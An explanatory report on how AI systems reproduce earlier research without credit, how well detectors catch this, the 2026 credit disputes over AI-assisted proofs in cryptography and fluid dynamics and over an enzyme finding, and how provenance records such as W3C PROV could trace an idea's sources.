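One of the published examples proposed "semantic resonance uncertainty quantification", a way to estimate how far to trust a language model's answer. Lin, Trivedi and Sun had released a method for the same purpose in 2023. Both methods compare a model's answers to the same question and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the answers may be unreliable.

| Step | Lin, Trivedi and Sun | AI proposal |
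|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask the model the same question several times | Ask the model for several independent lines of reasoning |
| 2 | Score how similar each pair of answers is | Score how strongly each pair of lines supports each other |
| 3 | Use the scores as the links of a weighted graph | Use the scores as the links of a "resonance graph" |
| 4 | Calculate uncertainty from the shape of the graph | Calculate uncertainty from the shape of the graph |

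The proposal adds to the 2023 paper by comparing lines of reasoning as well as answers. A researcher who knew that paper could fairly have presented the idea as a variation on it. The problem is the missing citation, which is hard to spot because the proposal uses new vocabulary. A reader who searched for "resonance graph" would not find the earlier paper.

### What the instruction changed

In an ordinary novelty review, experts can easily miss a paper they have never read. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume plagiarism and look for the source, which often took more than an hour per document. Gupta and Pruthi compare this to looking for software bugs, where someone who assumes bugs exist will find more of them, and others can then confirm they are real. Gupta gave six of his ten published examples a 4 or 5, although earlier evaluations had missed the overlap.

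The instruction probably produced false alarms as well. Source authors lowered the experts' scores by one point in 33% of cases and by two or more in 22%. Their disagreement deserves weight because they know their own papers best and stood to gain from a finding that someone had borrowed from them. Before those corrections, Gupta had flagged six of his ten documents (60%), while the other experts had flagged 12 of their 40 (30%). His documents may have contained more borrowing, or he may have been more inclined to see it because he had helped design the study.

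The paper's public peer reviews were mixed. One reviewer wanted it revised and resubmitted, while another considered it close to deserving an award. Gupta and Pruthi later won an outstanding paper award for it at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Because the sample was small (12 cases in 50 documents), the true rate for similar documents could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. Reviewers also objected that most documents had a single rater and came from a single agent.

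The most serious objection was that no expert had examined human proposals under the same instruction, so nobody can tell how much of the 24% is specific to AI. An expert who spent an hour looking might find that many human proposals also resemble earlier papers.

Gupta and Pruthi responded by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet search the peer reviews of 990 human-written papers for complaints of similar overlap. About 3% of the papers had such complaints, with rates from 0.8% to 6.3% across the four conferences. But those reviewers had not been told to presume plagiarism, unlike the experts who checked the AI proposals, so the two groups differed in their instructions as well as in whose work they read. The comparison makes a real difference between people and AI more plausible, but doesn't show how large it is. A better test would mix human and AI proposals, hide who wrote them and ask the same experts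 to look for sources in both.

### Rates for newer models

In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 3,000 ideas, 100 from each of 30 recent machine-learning papers. A second model compared each idea with the most similar earlier papers and classified 837 (28%) as already done. Human checkers examined 15 of these and agreed on nine. If the same proportion holds for all 837, about 17% of the 3,000 ideas repeated an earlier paper, though with so few checks the figure could be anywhere from 10% to 22%.

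The second model also missed some repeats. Using a different procedure, it had identified 400 ideas as new. The human checkers examined a sample of 45 and estimated that about 40% of the 400 had already been done. Their judgements were often difficult, and only one person checked each idea. The results therefore suggest that repetition was still common in 2026, but they can't show whether it had become more or less common since 2024.

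*IdeaTaste* gives a much lower rate and includes the human comparison that the 2025 study lacked. It applied the same automatic test to 1,136 human papers from 2026 on automated research and to equally large sets of proposals that DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced under four set-ups. The test checked whether each part of a document matched a similar paper from 2025 or earlier.

| Part that matched an earlier paper | Human papers | AI proposals |
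|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 8.4–12.7% |
| Motivation | 37.1% | 12.9–31.0% |
| Approach | 3.4% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0–0.1% |

The AI proposals repeated earlier work less often than the human papers on every measure. *IdeaTaste* points out that this doesn't make them more original, because some of the human papers continue a research group's own project from the year before. The test also relied on a model reading short summaries, so it could miss a disguised method that an expert would recognise. It measured repetition but not whether the earlier work was credited. The agents had instructions to name the closest papers they had found, and human authors may well have cited the work they were continuing.

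In mathematics, it is easier to check whether somebody has already solved a problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) draws on a public list of AI work on problems posed by Erdős. The list contained 57 solutions that AI had produced with little human help and that matched no known earlier work. People later found comparable earlier work for another 24, so about 30% of the 81 solutions that had seemed new had a precedent. Problem 397, for example, had already appeared in a 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

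The mathematicians who had listed those problems as open had missed the earlier solutions too. The count can also rise if somebody finds another old paper. After AI solved problem 728, KoishiChan, a forum participant who had often found precedents for AI proofs, looked for one and found nothing. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) says an earlier solution might still exist, since no search can rule it out.

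### Memory, retrieval or coincidence

A model can repeat a paper because it memorised the paper in training. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that since models are known to reproduce passages of their training text, they will probably reproduce ideas and proofs too, often in new words. This is reasonable, but copying of ideas is harder to test for than copying of text, because two people can have the same idea independently.

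*IdeaTaste* includes one test of memorisation. The training data for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ended in March 2026, so the model might have seen papers from January to March but not those from April to August. If it was recalling papers, its ideas should have matched the earlier group better. After adjusting for how closely the human papers in each group resembled one another, the ideas matched the earlier group better in nine of 16 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Memory therefore doesn't seem to explain the matches in that test. It could still matter for older and more famous papers, which appear many times in training data.

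A system can also retrieve a paper and use its method without citing it. Si's agent had instructions not to copy or build on the papers it retrieved, but this may not be enough, because a single paper can dominate an idea. When Wang and colleagues gave models eight papers per idea, the same paper had the greatest influence on all four parts of the idea in 39.5% of cases. In one example, a single paper accounted for 85% of the measured influence on the approach.

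Sometimes the model reaches the same idea as researchers independently. In Liu's experiment, 407 of the 3,000 ideas included a contribution that researchers published only after March 2026. Sonnet 4.6's training data ended in January, so it could not have copied those papers. Human checkers found older precedents for some of the ideas, but if their estimate is right, roughly 240 had none. The model and the later researchers started from the same published paper, and some next steps are probably obvious to anyone who reads it.

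When an AI idea matches earlier work, it can be impossible to tell from the idea alone whether the match is a coincidence or the work was in the model's training data. *IdeaTaste* describes an AI proposal called LARC and a human-written paper from 2026 called ReMoE. Both retrain a model made of many specialised parts, only some of which fit in a device's fast memory, so that it keeps reusing the parts it has just loaded. The AI agent could search only papers from 2025 or earlier, which suggests coincidence. But its underlying model came out in mid-2026 or later, so its training data may have included ReMoE.

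### Why plagiarism software misses borrowed methods

Traditional plagiarism software looks for runs of words that two documents share. Changing every sixth word of a passage leaves no run of six words intact. A language model changes far more words than that when it rewrites a method, even if it keeps every step. Wahle (2026), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, reports that widely used systems such as Turnitin often miss machine-paraphrased text.

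Gupta and Pruthi tested plagiarism detection on 480 proposals written by a GPT-4o agent, each deliberately plagiarised from one paper. They tried Turnitin, the literature-search system OpenScholar, and language models with and without access to an academic search engine. None was reliable unless the researchers gave it the source paper. Finding the right paper among millions was therefore harder than recognising the overlap once it was found.

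Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on newer software. They rewrote each of 100 recent papers as four research proposals, disguised to different degrees. The lightest disguise changed "we did" to "we will", and the heaviest gave the same method a new starting point, new names and a new order. A check based on shared keywords caught 90 of the 100 lightest disguises and none of the other 300. The filter from Si's agent caught every disguise in the main test, but it also rejected 96% of the 400 ideas that the second model had identified as new, which made it useless in practice.

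Their own system, ClaimNov, breaks a proposal into a few separate claims about its problem, method, resources or results. It finds the most similar claims in earlier papers, and a language model rates how fully each one covers the new claim. A stronger model then uses those ratings to judge whether one paper already does what the proposal describes. ClaimNov caught 97% of the disguises and rejected only 1.5% of the 400 ideas.

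ClaimNov did much worse on repetition that nobody had planted. Of the nine ideas that human checkers agreed had already been done, a version of it rejected one. A simpler method, in which the model read the closest abstracts directly, rejected seven, but it also rejected three of the six that the checkers considered new. The planted examples were disguised papers, each containing all of one source's contributions, whereas an ordinary AI idea may share only its central method with an earlier paper. High scores on planted examples are therefore a poor predictor of how well a detector will work on real cases.

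Searching a large collection for possible sources has become more reliable. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to trace 200 AI-written papers to their sources among 100,000 articles. Each AI-written paper merged two to four real ones. The winning team's system searched for one sentence at a time, by both wording and meaning, and placed 85% of the sources among its top ten results. A standard keyword search, which gives more weight to rare words, placed 58% there.

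Shared words can therefore help find a source even when they can't prove that anyone borrowed from it. A paraphrase usually keeps technical terms, because replacing them would change the meaning, and a few rare terms can single out one article among thousands. But the organisers had deliberately selected papers that retained traces of their sources, and a full paper offers many more clues than a one-page idea. In a less controlled set, some papers had so little connection to their supposed sources that the organisers questioned whether they were plagiarism.

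### Is it plagiarism if nobody meant to copy?

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* uses the term "automated plagiarism" for misattribution that comes from how a model generates text, whatever the researcher intended. The term fits the harm because a scientist loses the same credit whether or not the omission was deliberate. But "plagiarism" usually also implies blame, which a model can't deserve. A reviewer of Gupta and Pruthi's paper made a similar distinction about people, who may forget or reinvent earlier work without stealing it.

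If an AI system suggests an existing method without credit, that is a fault in the system, like a wrong citation. It becomes idea plagiarism when a person or company presents the method as new. The 24% is best understood as a rate of uncredited overlap in AI-written text, not of misconduct by scientists.

Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a commentary in which scientists there and at the NIH hold researchers responsible for proper attribution. This is right in principle, because the researcher decides whether to publish and gains the credit. However, researchers can't be expected to find every precedent when experts need an hour to check each document and detectors still miss most naturally occurring cases. It would be fairer to ask whether they searched seriously, including for the same steps under other names,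 and whether they added a citation once someone pointed out a source. A scientist who refuses to add it can no longer call the omission accidental. The same standard should apply to people who reinvent a method without AI.

Developers are also responsible for crediting earlier work when they publish a system's ideas or proofs as evidence that it can produce original work. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician complained that the AI's paper did not properly cite earlier, closely related ideas. The omission doesn't affect the proof, but OpenAI could have asked specialists to supply the missing references before releasing it.

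## Who gets credit when an AI result resembles a scientist's unpublished work?

A reader who suspects that an AI idea repeats a published paper can compare the two and check the dates. Unpublished work is harder to compare, because it may exist only in drafts, emails and conversations. Some of those conversations may be with an AI model whose developer later announces a similar result. Such overlaps arose in 2026 in cryptography (July), mathematics (early September) and biology (later in September).

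### Two proofs, three hours apart

Unclonable encryption uses quantum physics to stop a thief from turning one encrypted message into two that both reveal the text once the key is known. It works because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord introduced the modern framework in 2019, but the known schemes were either inefficient or secure only under certain assumptions. In late July 2026, two papers submitted three hours apart proved that an efficient scheme can be secure without those assumptions. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, wrote one. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at different University of California campuses, wrote the other. Both papers credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas.

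Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that Ragavan and Sahai had heard the speaker pose the question in the same talk earlier that month, at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. OpenAI had only just released the model, so neither could have tried it much sooner.

The researchers used the model differently. Ragavan, who had failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier, ran it in two-hour stretches, checked its progress, redirected it when necessary and then tidied its rough draft. Ananth and Sahai ran it through a system built at UCLA that has models propose and criticise solutions, and then refined and verified the result. The overlap emerged when Ragavan sent his proof to a friend, Yao-Ting Lin, Ananth's doctoral student. Lin was in a meeting with Ananth at the time, hearing about the other proof.

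Collisions like this will probably become common. Suppose 50 people hear an open problem at a talk, and each has a 5% chance of giving it to a model that can solve it. The chance that at least two of them give it to such a model is about 72%. Ananth told Hall that when someone mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it".

Hall's account contains no accusation of copying. A three-hour lead is too short to give either paper sole priority, so it would be fairer to treat the two as simultaneous. The three researchers chose the problem, directed the work and checked it, but how much credit they deserve for the ideas is a separate question, because they say the model supplied the main ones. The speaker at the Simons Institute also deserves some credit, because posing the question clearly to the right audience was enough to get it solved twice within the month.

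### What the rival fluid results prove

The September dispute concerned the equations of fluid motion, and it is easy to misjudge without knowing which group proved what. For a fluid of constant density, the Navier–Stokes equations are usually written as

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the pushes on it. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

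Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which they call a blow-up or singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Its official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Statements A and B say that smooth motion always continues when no outside force acts. Statements C and D say that it can break down, and they permit a smooth outside force.

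| Result | Viscosity | Outside force | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler blow-up, 2023 | No | Rough | Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa |
| Euler blow-up, August 2026 | No | Smooth | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with several AI models |
| Euler blow-up, September 2026 | No | None | OpenAI's agents |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up, September 2026 | Yes | Smooth | OpenAI's agents |

Buckmaster is a mathematician at New York University. Alpöge works at Anthropic, though Buckmaster describes their collaboration as purely personal. They also thought they had found a blow-up for an easier version of the Navier–Stokes equations with weaker friction, but had not finished checking it.

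The strategy came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and add them up to get a blow-up. The trouble is that the forces behind the layers also add up, and the total can be rough even if every part is smooth. A much simpler sum shows why:

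a₁ sin(2x) + a₂ sin(4x) + a₃ sin(8x) + …

Each derivative makes the nth term 2ⁿ times larger. If aₙ is 1/2ⁿ, the sum is finite, but the terms of its first derivative never shrink and those of its second derivative keep growing, so the sum is not smooth. If aₙ is 1/2^(n²), the terms shrink faster than any number of derivatives can enlarge them, and the sum is smooth. Both AI-assisted groups seem to have found a way to control the force in the real equations, where this is far harder.

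That makes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the easiest people to credit. Buckmaster attributed the basic idea to them and said Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society (2026) stressed that OpenAI's solution followed a strategy closely related to theirs and Fan Zheng's, and that OpenAI's paper cites the relevant work. But the main text of OpenAI's announcement, which far more people will read than the 166-page proof, mentions none of them. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta it "would have been nice to do this ourselves" and that he was happy for Buckmaster.

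### Two accounts of one week

The dates below come from Buckmaster's public statement and from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge get their Euler blow-up, after most of a year of slow progress |
| 22 August | The proof-checking program Lean confirms it |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
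| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems have fallen, and tries its model on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI to say he has work "in this area" and will post it shortly |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof, 88 hours after the first agents started |
| 6 September | Lean verification ends, and Buckmaster speaks twice with OpenAI |
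| 7 September | Just before midnight, Buckmaster releases the Euler work and his statement |
| 8 September | OpenAI releases its proof |

OpenAI admits that the rumour prompted its effort. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we were curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The rumour was wrong, since they had not solved a Millennium Prize problem.

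OpenAI says it contacted the pair after it had verified its proof. Buckmaster says he had emailed first, three days earlier, and received a reply the same day asking for details "to avoid competing here". These accounts are compatible, but OpenAI's omits that at least one of its mathematicians knew about Buckmaster's work before the agents finished. His email, as he quotes it, revealed no mathematics, so it cannot have supplied the method.

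They also differ on how much people helped. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that its model had just been given the problem statement, with very little human input. During the call, he says, he learned that a whole team had worked on the problem and had tried easier ones first. OpenAI's published account is close to this second version. Its staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler success, gave them the Euler proof to work from and used Codex, the company's coding agent, to combine the best insights from different groups. Around 10,000 agents ran at once, and the solution took about 130 billion output tokens (word fragments). OpenAI's staff therefore deserve some credit for managing the search, though nothing in either account suggests that they supplied the key mathematical step.

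### The authorship offers

OpenAI made two offers on 6 September, according to Buckmaster, who declined both. Under the first, he and Alpöge could publish their Euler result, and OpenAI would publish its Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster alone could write the paper presenting OpenAI's result and acknowledge that its model had found it. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from the authorship and called it annoying that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. He also says OpenAI offered to call the pair the "closest humans to the problem".

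Buckmaster recalls that when he said he would go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, attributes the remark to Bubeck but presents it as Buckmaster's allegation. OpenAI says it was trying in the same talks to offer a concurrent release and recognise the pair's priority, and that it offered to show them all its prompts and later the proof. Quanta found that the parties gave different accounts of the conversations, and no recording has settled which is right.

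The second offer would have been bad even if OpenAI described its own work accurately. Neither Buckmaster nor Alpöge had proved the Navier–Stokes result, and Buckmaster hadn't seen the proof, so any reason this gave for leaving Alpöge off the paper applied equally to Buckmaster. If their earlier work had earned them a place, Alpöge's employer was irrelevant. The first offer was more reasonable, since it would have let the groups publish their own results in the order they had proved them.

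In the end, OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on forced Euler and took credit for Navier–Stokes. On the public evidence, this split is fair if the method is credited to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's credit for Navier–Stokes also depends on its agents not having learned from the pair's drafts.

### Did OpenAI's system learn from the private drafts?

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had had access to those sessions or been trained on them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that "I am not accusing anyone of anything".

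The word "forced" first made him suspicious. He and Alpöge had quietly chosen to work toward statements C and D, the two of the four official statements that allow a force, and he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. He doubted that a model given only the problem statement would take it within days. OpenAI says it assigned all four statements to its agents, which could explain why they considered the forced case without knowing of his work. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the published papers on forced blow-ups.

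The resemblance is weak evidence of a leak because both groups could read those papers. Suppose two results would look this similar 80% of the time if the model had learned from the drafts, and 60% of the time if both groups had only followed the same papers. The resemblance would then multiply the odds of a leak by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3.

The Euler results count somewhat against a leak. The drafts described a blow-up with a smooth force, but OpenAI's agents produced one with no force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not done. OpenAI also says the proofs differ significantly. Direct copying is therefore unlikely, but the drafts could have influenced the result less directly, since a model could learn a technique from one proof and apply it to another.

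OpenAI's denial became stronger within two days. On 8 September it said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It also said it could not rule out the unlikely possibility that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. In a statement to the New York Times the next evening, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company called it "impossible" that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months had affected the system, through training or otherwise.

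The second statement is stronger but narrower. The two months it covers include the breakthrough of 15 August, which matters most, but not the earlier part of a project that lasted most of a year. It also covers Buckmaster's prompts but not Alpöge's. Both statements could therefore be true. OpenAI may have checked its training data between the two statements, but outsiders have only its word for the result.

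Buckmaster said he paid OpenAI a large bill from his research funds, but the public reports don't include what kind of account he had or whether he had opted out of training. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI may train on personal ChatGPT and Codex content unless the user opts out, but excludes business products and its API by default. If the drafts went through a business account, OpenAI's standard rules would have kept them out of training.

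Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put unpublished drafts into an OpenAI product. OpenAI started work because of a rumour about them, and both groups drew on the same published strategy. It is not established that OpenAI trained any model on the drafts, or that doing so would have helped.

Lean has checked the proof, but Quanta Magazine notes that people still have to confirm that the statement Lean verified matches the intended one. When Popular AI reported on 13 September, the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reported that mathematicians had not yet independently accepted the result, and that the institute's prize rules require a solution to appear first in an approved academic outlet. The solution must then stand for at least two years and win general acceptance, so even a paper published this December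 could not qualify before December 2028. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize money. The result also leaves open whether a viscous fluid can blow up without any outside force, which many people take to be the problem.

### The enzyme system

A similar question arose later in September about Anthropic, Alpöge's employer. On 23 September, the company credited its Claude agents with discovering an enzyme system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, of the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery matched his team's unpublished work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

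Anthropic should face the same standard as OpenAI. Because the team shared its research with Claude, the information could have entered a later model's training data, but this does not show that it did. Finding out would require knowing when the team shared the material, whether its account allowed training, and when the training data ended for the model the agents used. If the training data ended before the team first shared its work, training could not explain the match. It would also help to know how much of the finding followed from published papers or public databases, since an expert team and a capable model could both have found it there.

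The case also shows that the word "discovery" is ambiguous. If Mestre's team already had the finding, Anthropic's agents were not the first to know it, even if they reached it by themselves. The custom of giving priority to whoever publishes first would favour Anthropic. But that custom exists partly to encourage scientists to share what they find, and it works badly if sharing a draft with a research tool helps the tool's maker to publish first. Anthropic could call the finding an independent result and acknowledge the Copenhagen team's earlier work, if the team can show when it did that work. The company would lose little by doing so unless its main purpose was to show that AI had been first.

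### What each route would leave behind

Two groups can get the same result because they read the same papers, one group's private data reached the other, one of them heard a rumour about where to look, or they solved the problem independently. More than one of these can be true.

If two groups relied on the same papers, their results should share what is in those papers and differ elsewhere. The Navier–Stokes case fits this pattern fairly well, and OpenAI's claim that the proofs differ is consistent with it. If one group's system had learned from the other group's drafts, the best evidence would be shared peculiarities that appear in no public source, such as an unusual intermediate step, an unnecessary assumption or the same mistake. Specialists could look for these now that both groups have released their proofs. Finding none would not prove that the system hadn't learned from the drafts,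 because a model can learn a method without its peculiarities.

A rumour affects the timing of a result more than its content. It can still be very valuable, because it can help people decide which problem is worth the money. Suppose an attempt costs $3 million, roughly in line with Bubeck's estimate that OpenAI's effort cost several million. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a company should expect to spend $300 million per solution. If a rumour raises that chance to 20%, the expected cost falls to $15 million. The rumour that led OpenAI to try all the open Millennium Prize problems would have been useful even if it were false, because the company solved one of them.

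Independence is harder to define when both groups use the same model. Scientists usually treat two independent discoveries as more impressive than one, but in the July case the same model found the core ideas both times. Although the three researchers worked independently, their papers are more like the work of two students with the same tutor than two separate discoveries. The papers still give some reassurance that the result is right, because different people checked it.

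### Do users' ideas pass to the platforms?

Cao (2025) argued in *Black Box Absorption*, almost a year before these disputes, that AI platforms can take in and reuse their users' new ideas. Cao describes the risk as one to "idea units", meaning the working logic of an idea apart from its wording, such as a decision rule or the step that makes a method work. Users have to explain an idea clearly to get help with it, so the platform receives it in a form that is easy to reuse.

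Cao describes how one user's idea could reach another through a model's training data. The terms of service often give the provider a broad licence to use what people type to improve its services. The provider logs the conversation and may sample it for human reviewers, who rate or rewrite the model's answers. The best exchanges may go into a training set, and the next model may learn the idea and include it in an answer to someone else, at which point nobody can trace it back to the person who had it.

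Each of those stages is possible, but an idea has to pass through all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that the provider keeps a conversation and may train on it, a 5% chance that it selects that conversation, a 5% chance that the model learns the idea from it, and a 10% chance that the idea later comes out in recognisable form. The overall chance is then about 1 in 8,000, so Cao could be right about platforms in general but wrong about most individual cases. Out of a million such ideas, about 125 would reappear, and their owners would have no way of knowing.

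Some evidence on the learning stage comes from Fortier and colleagues' metaphor experiment, in which a single unusual example did not change the model's habits, though several copies did. One conversation about a new theorem may therefore have little effect on the model. But the experiment measured a stylistic habit. Also, a scientist who discusses the same proof for months would supply many copies.

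The September cases fit Cao's account but don't confirm it. In both, scientists had given unpublished work to a company that later announced a related result. But such overlaps will also arise by chance, because leading scientists work on the most promising problems and the companies try the same ones. In the Navier–Stokes case, the only confirmed transfer of information was the rumour, which could have spread without an AI platform. Joseph Perla, who runs an AI software company, told Axios that reading chats and copying ideas is "what all the labs do every day", but his remark is no stronger evidence than OpenAI's denial.

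An experiment could test absorption. Mathematicians could write 200 small new methods, enter a random half of them into personal accounts that allow training, and keep the other half offline. After the next model came out, they would give it a problem for each method and count how often it used their method. The offline half would show how often the model finds such methods on its own. If the model used none of the 100 shared methods, the true rate of absorption would probably be below 3%. That would rule out routine absorption but not rare cases like the example above.

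Cao's argument about power is better supported than his argument about data. He points out that a platform has the computing power, engineers and distribution to exploit an idea faster than the person who came up with it. OpenAI spent millions of dollars and took 88 hours, while Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for most of a year. A company with that advantage could overtake its customers without seeing anything they had typed.

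His remedies mainly address the data problem. He proposes that users decide for each idea whether the platform may keep it, show it to reviewers or train on it, with the option of making no retention the default. They should also be able to trace what happened to an idea and share in the benefit if it improves a product. Tracing would require records that providers don't now give users. Letting users control how their ideas are used looks practical, since companies already let some users opt out of training. Payment would be much harder, because it depends on measuring how much one conversation changed a model.

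### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published the declaration "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Tao (2026), one of the 25, announced it online and invited others to sign. A week later, it had over 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

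The misalignment in the title is between the technology industry and mathematics, Howlett explains in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. Caixin's *科技公司疑“截胡”人类成果 25位菲尔兹奖得主联名抗议* (2026) also reports the medallists' warning that AI's ability to produce finished results threatens every creative profession that depends on intellectual training, because their members will have to work out how to preserve the original purpose of their work.

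Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend weeks making their Euler proof readable before anyone saw it. When they learned that word had reached OpenAI, they released it early, and Buckmaster apologised that the Euler write-up "can only be described as AI slop". Mathematicians therefore got the result sooner, but in a form that was harder to learn from.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb. He thinks it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof, and that this need not be a fault. Nguyen works for a company that builds such systems, but his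 historical point is sound. It doesn't help with credit, because people can learn to understand a proof years later, when it may be too late to establish whose unpublished work contributed to it.

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, disagreed with the letter and published a post on 17 September explaining why he had not signed it. The number of signatures shows that the concern is widespread, but the letter adds no evidence about user data because most signatories had no private knowledge of what happened at OpenAI.

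### Using a tool whose maker may compete

Mills asks whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work. Some have become more guarded, including the young mathematician in the autumn survey who was afraid to discuss ongoing research. Others are becoming more open to using AI. Martínez-Zoroa had found that it didn't suit the way he worked, but told Quanta after the September results, "I'll have to adapt, clearly". Cao predicted this pressure. Avoiding AI slows a scientist's work immediately, while the risk of losing an idea is uncertain and comes later, so many will keep using the tools even if they distrust them.

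The simplest precaution is to keep unpublished ideas out of any account that allows training, although this would not have stopped the rumour that reached OpenAI. According to Popular AI, a business account or the programming interface is safer by default than a personal account, but personal users can opt out of training. Universities could buy suitable accounts for everyone, so that a doctoral student's ideas have the same protection as a professor's.

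Scientists can protect themselves from rumours by publishing sooner. A short public note with a precise theorem and a Lean file would have established Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority on forced Euler on 22 August, ten days before OpenAI started. But every company with a strong model would also have learned which route was working, and the pair would have had less time to reach Navier–Stokes themselves.

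## Can a record of sources show where an idea came from?

A dated file can prove that a scientist had a result by a certain day, but it can't show which earlier work led to the result. To trace an idea to its sources, people can use a log of the documents a system retrieved, the model's own list of the work it drew on, a researcher's notes on decisions, or an estimate of which training texts influenced the output.

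### Five kinds of record and four tests

A record of sources is complete if it includes every source that shaped the idea, and faithful if it is accurate about what each source contributed. It is verifiable if an outsider can check it, and confidential if people can keep and check it without exposing unpublished work.

| Record | How people make it | Complete? | Faithful? | Verifiable? | Confidential? |
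|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval log | Software saves each search and each document it shows the model | For retrieved documents only | On what the model received, not on what it used | Yes, if nobody could have edited it | Poorly, since searches reveal plans |
| Model's own list | The model names its sources as it writes | Only as far as the model admits | Sometimes wrong | Partly, by reading the sources | Usually, if the sources are public |
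| Decision record | The researcher notes choices during the work | Depends on diligence | Depends on honesty | Partly, against files and code | Yes, if the owner controls access |
| Training-data attribution | The developer calculates which training texts affected an output | Rarely, because of the cost | Uncertain | Only with the model and its training text | Poorly, if that text includes private data |
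| Dated deposit | Someone files the work, or a digital fingerprint of it, with an independent body | No, it need not name any sources | Yes, on content and date | Yes | Yes, with a fingerprint |

### Writing an idea's history in PROV

Records are easier to combine if they share a vocabulary. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published one called PROV in 2013. In PROV, an entity is a thing with a history, such as a paper, a dataset or an idea. An activity happens over a period and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. A derivation links an entity to an earlier one that it transforms or builds on.

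Suppose Ana, an engineer, asks a model for a way to find leaks in buried water pipes. The model retrieves a paper on locating whales by when their calls reach several underwater microphones, and another on how fast sound travels through plastic pipe. It proposes placing microphones along the pipe and working out a leak's position from differences in when its sound reaches them. In slightly simplified notation, the record would look like this.

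| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `entity(whale_paper)`, `entity(pipe_paper)`, `entity(leak_idea)` | The two sources and the idea |
| `activity(drafting, 14:00, 14:02)` | The two minutes the model spent writing |
| `agent(model)`, `agent(ana)` | The program and the person |
| `used(drafting, whale_paper)`, `used(drafting, pipe_paper)` | The model received both papers |
| `wasGeneratedBy(leak_idea, drafting)` | The drafting produced the idea |
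| `wasDerivedFrom(leak_idea, whale_paper, [borrowed="arrival times"])` | The idea took its method from the whale paper |
| `wasDerivedFrom(leak_idea, pipe_paper, [borrowed="speed of sound"])` | The idea took a physical fact from the pipe paper |
| `wasAssociatedWith(drafting, model)`, `actedOnBehalfOf(model, ana)` | The model wrote the idea for Ana |

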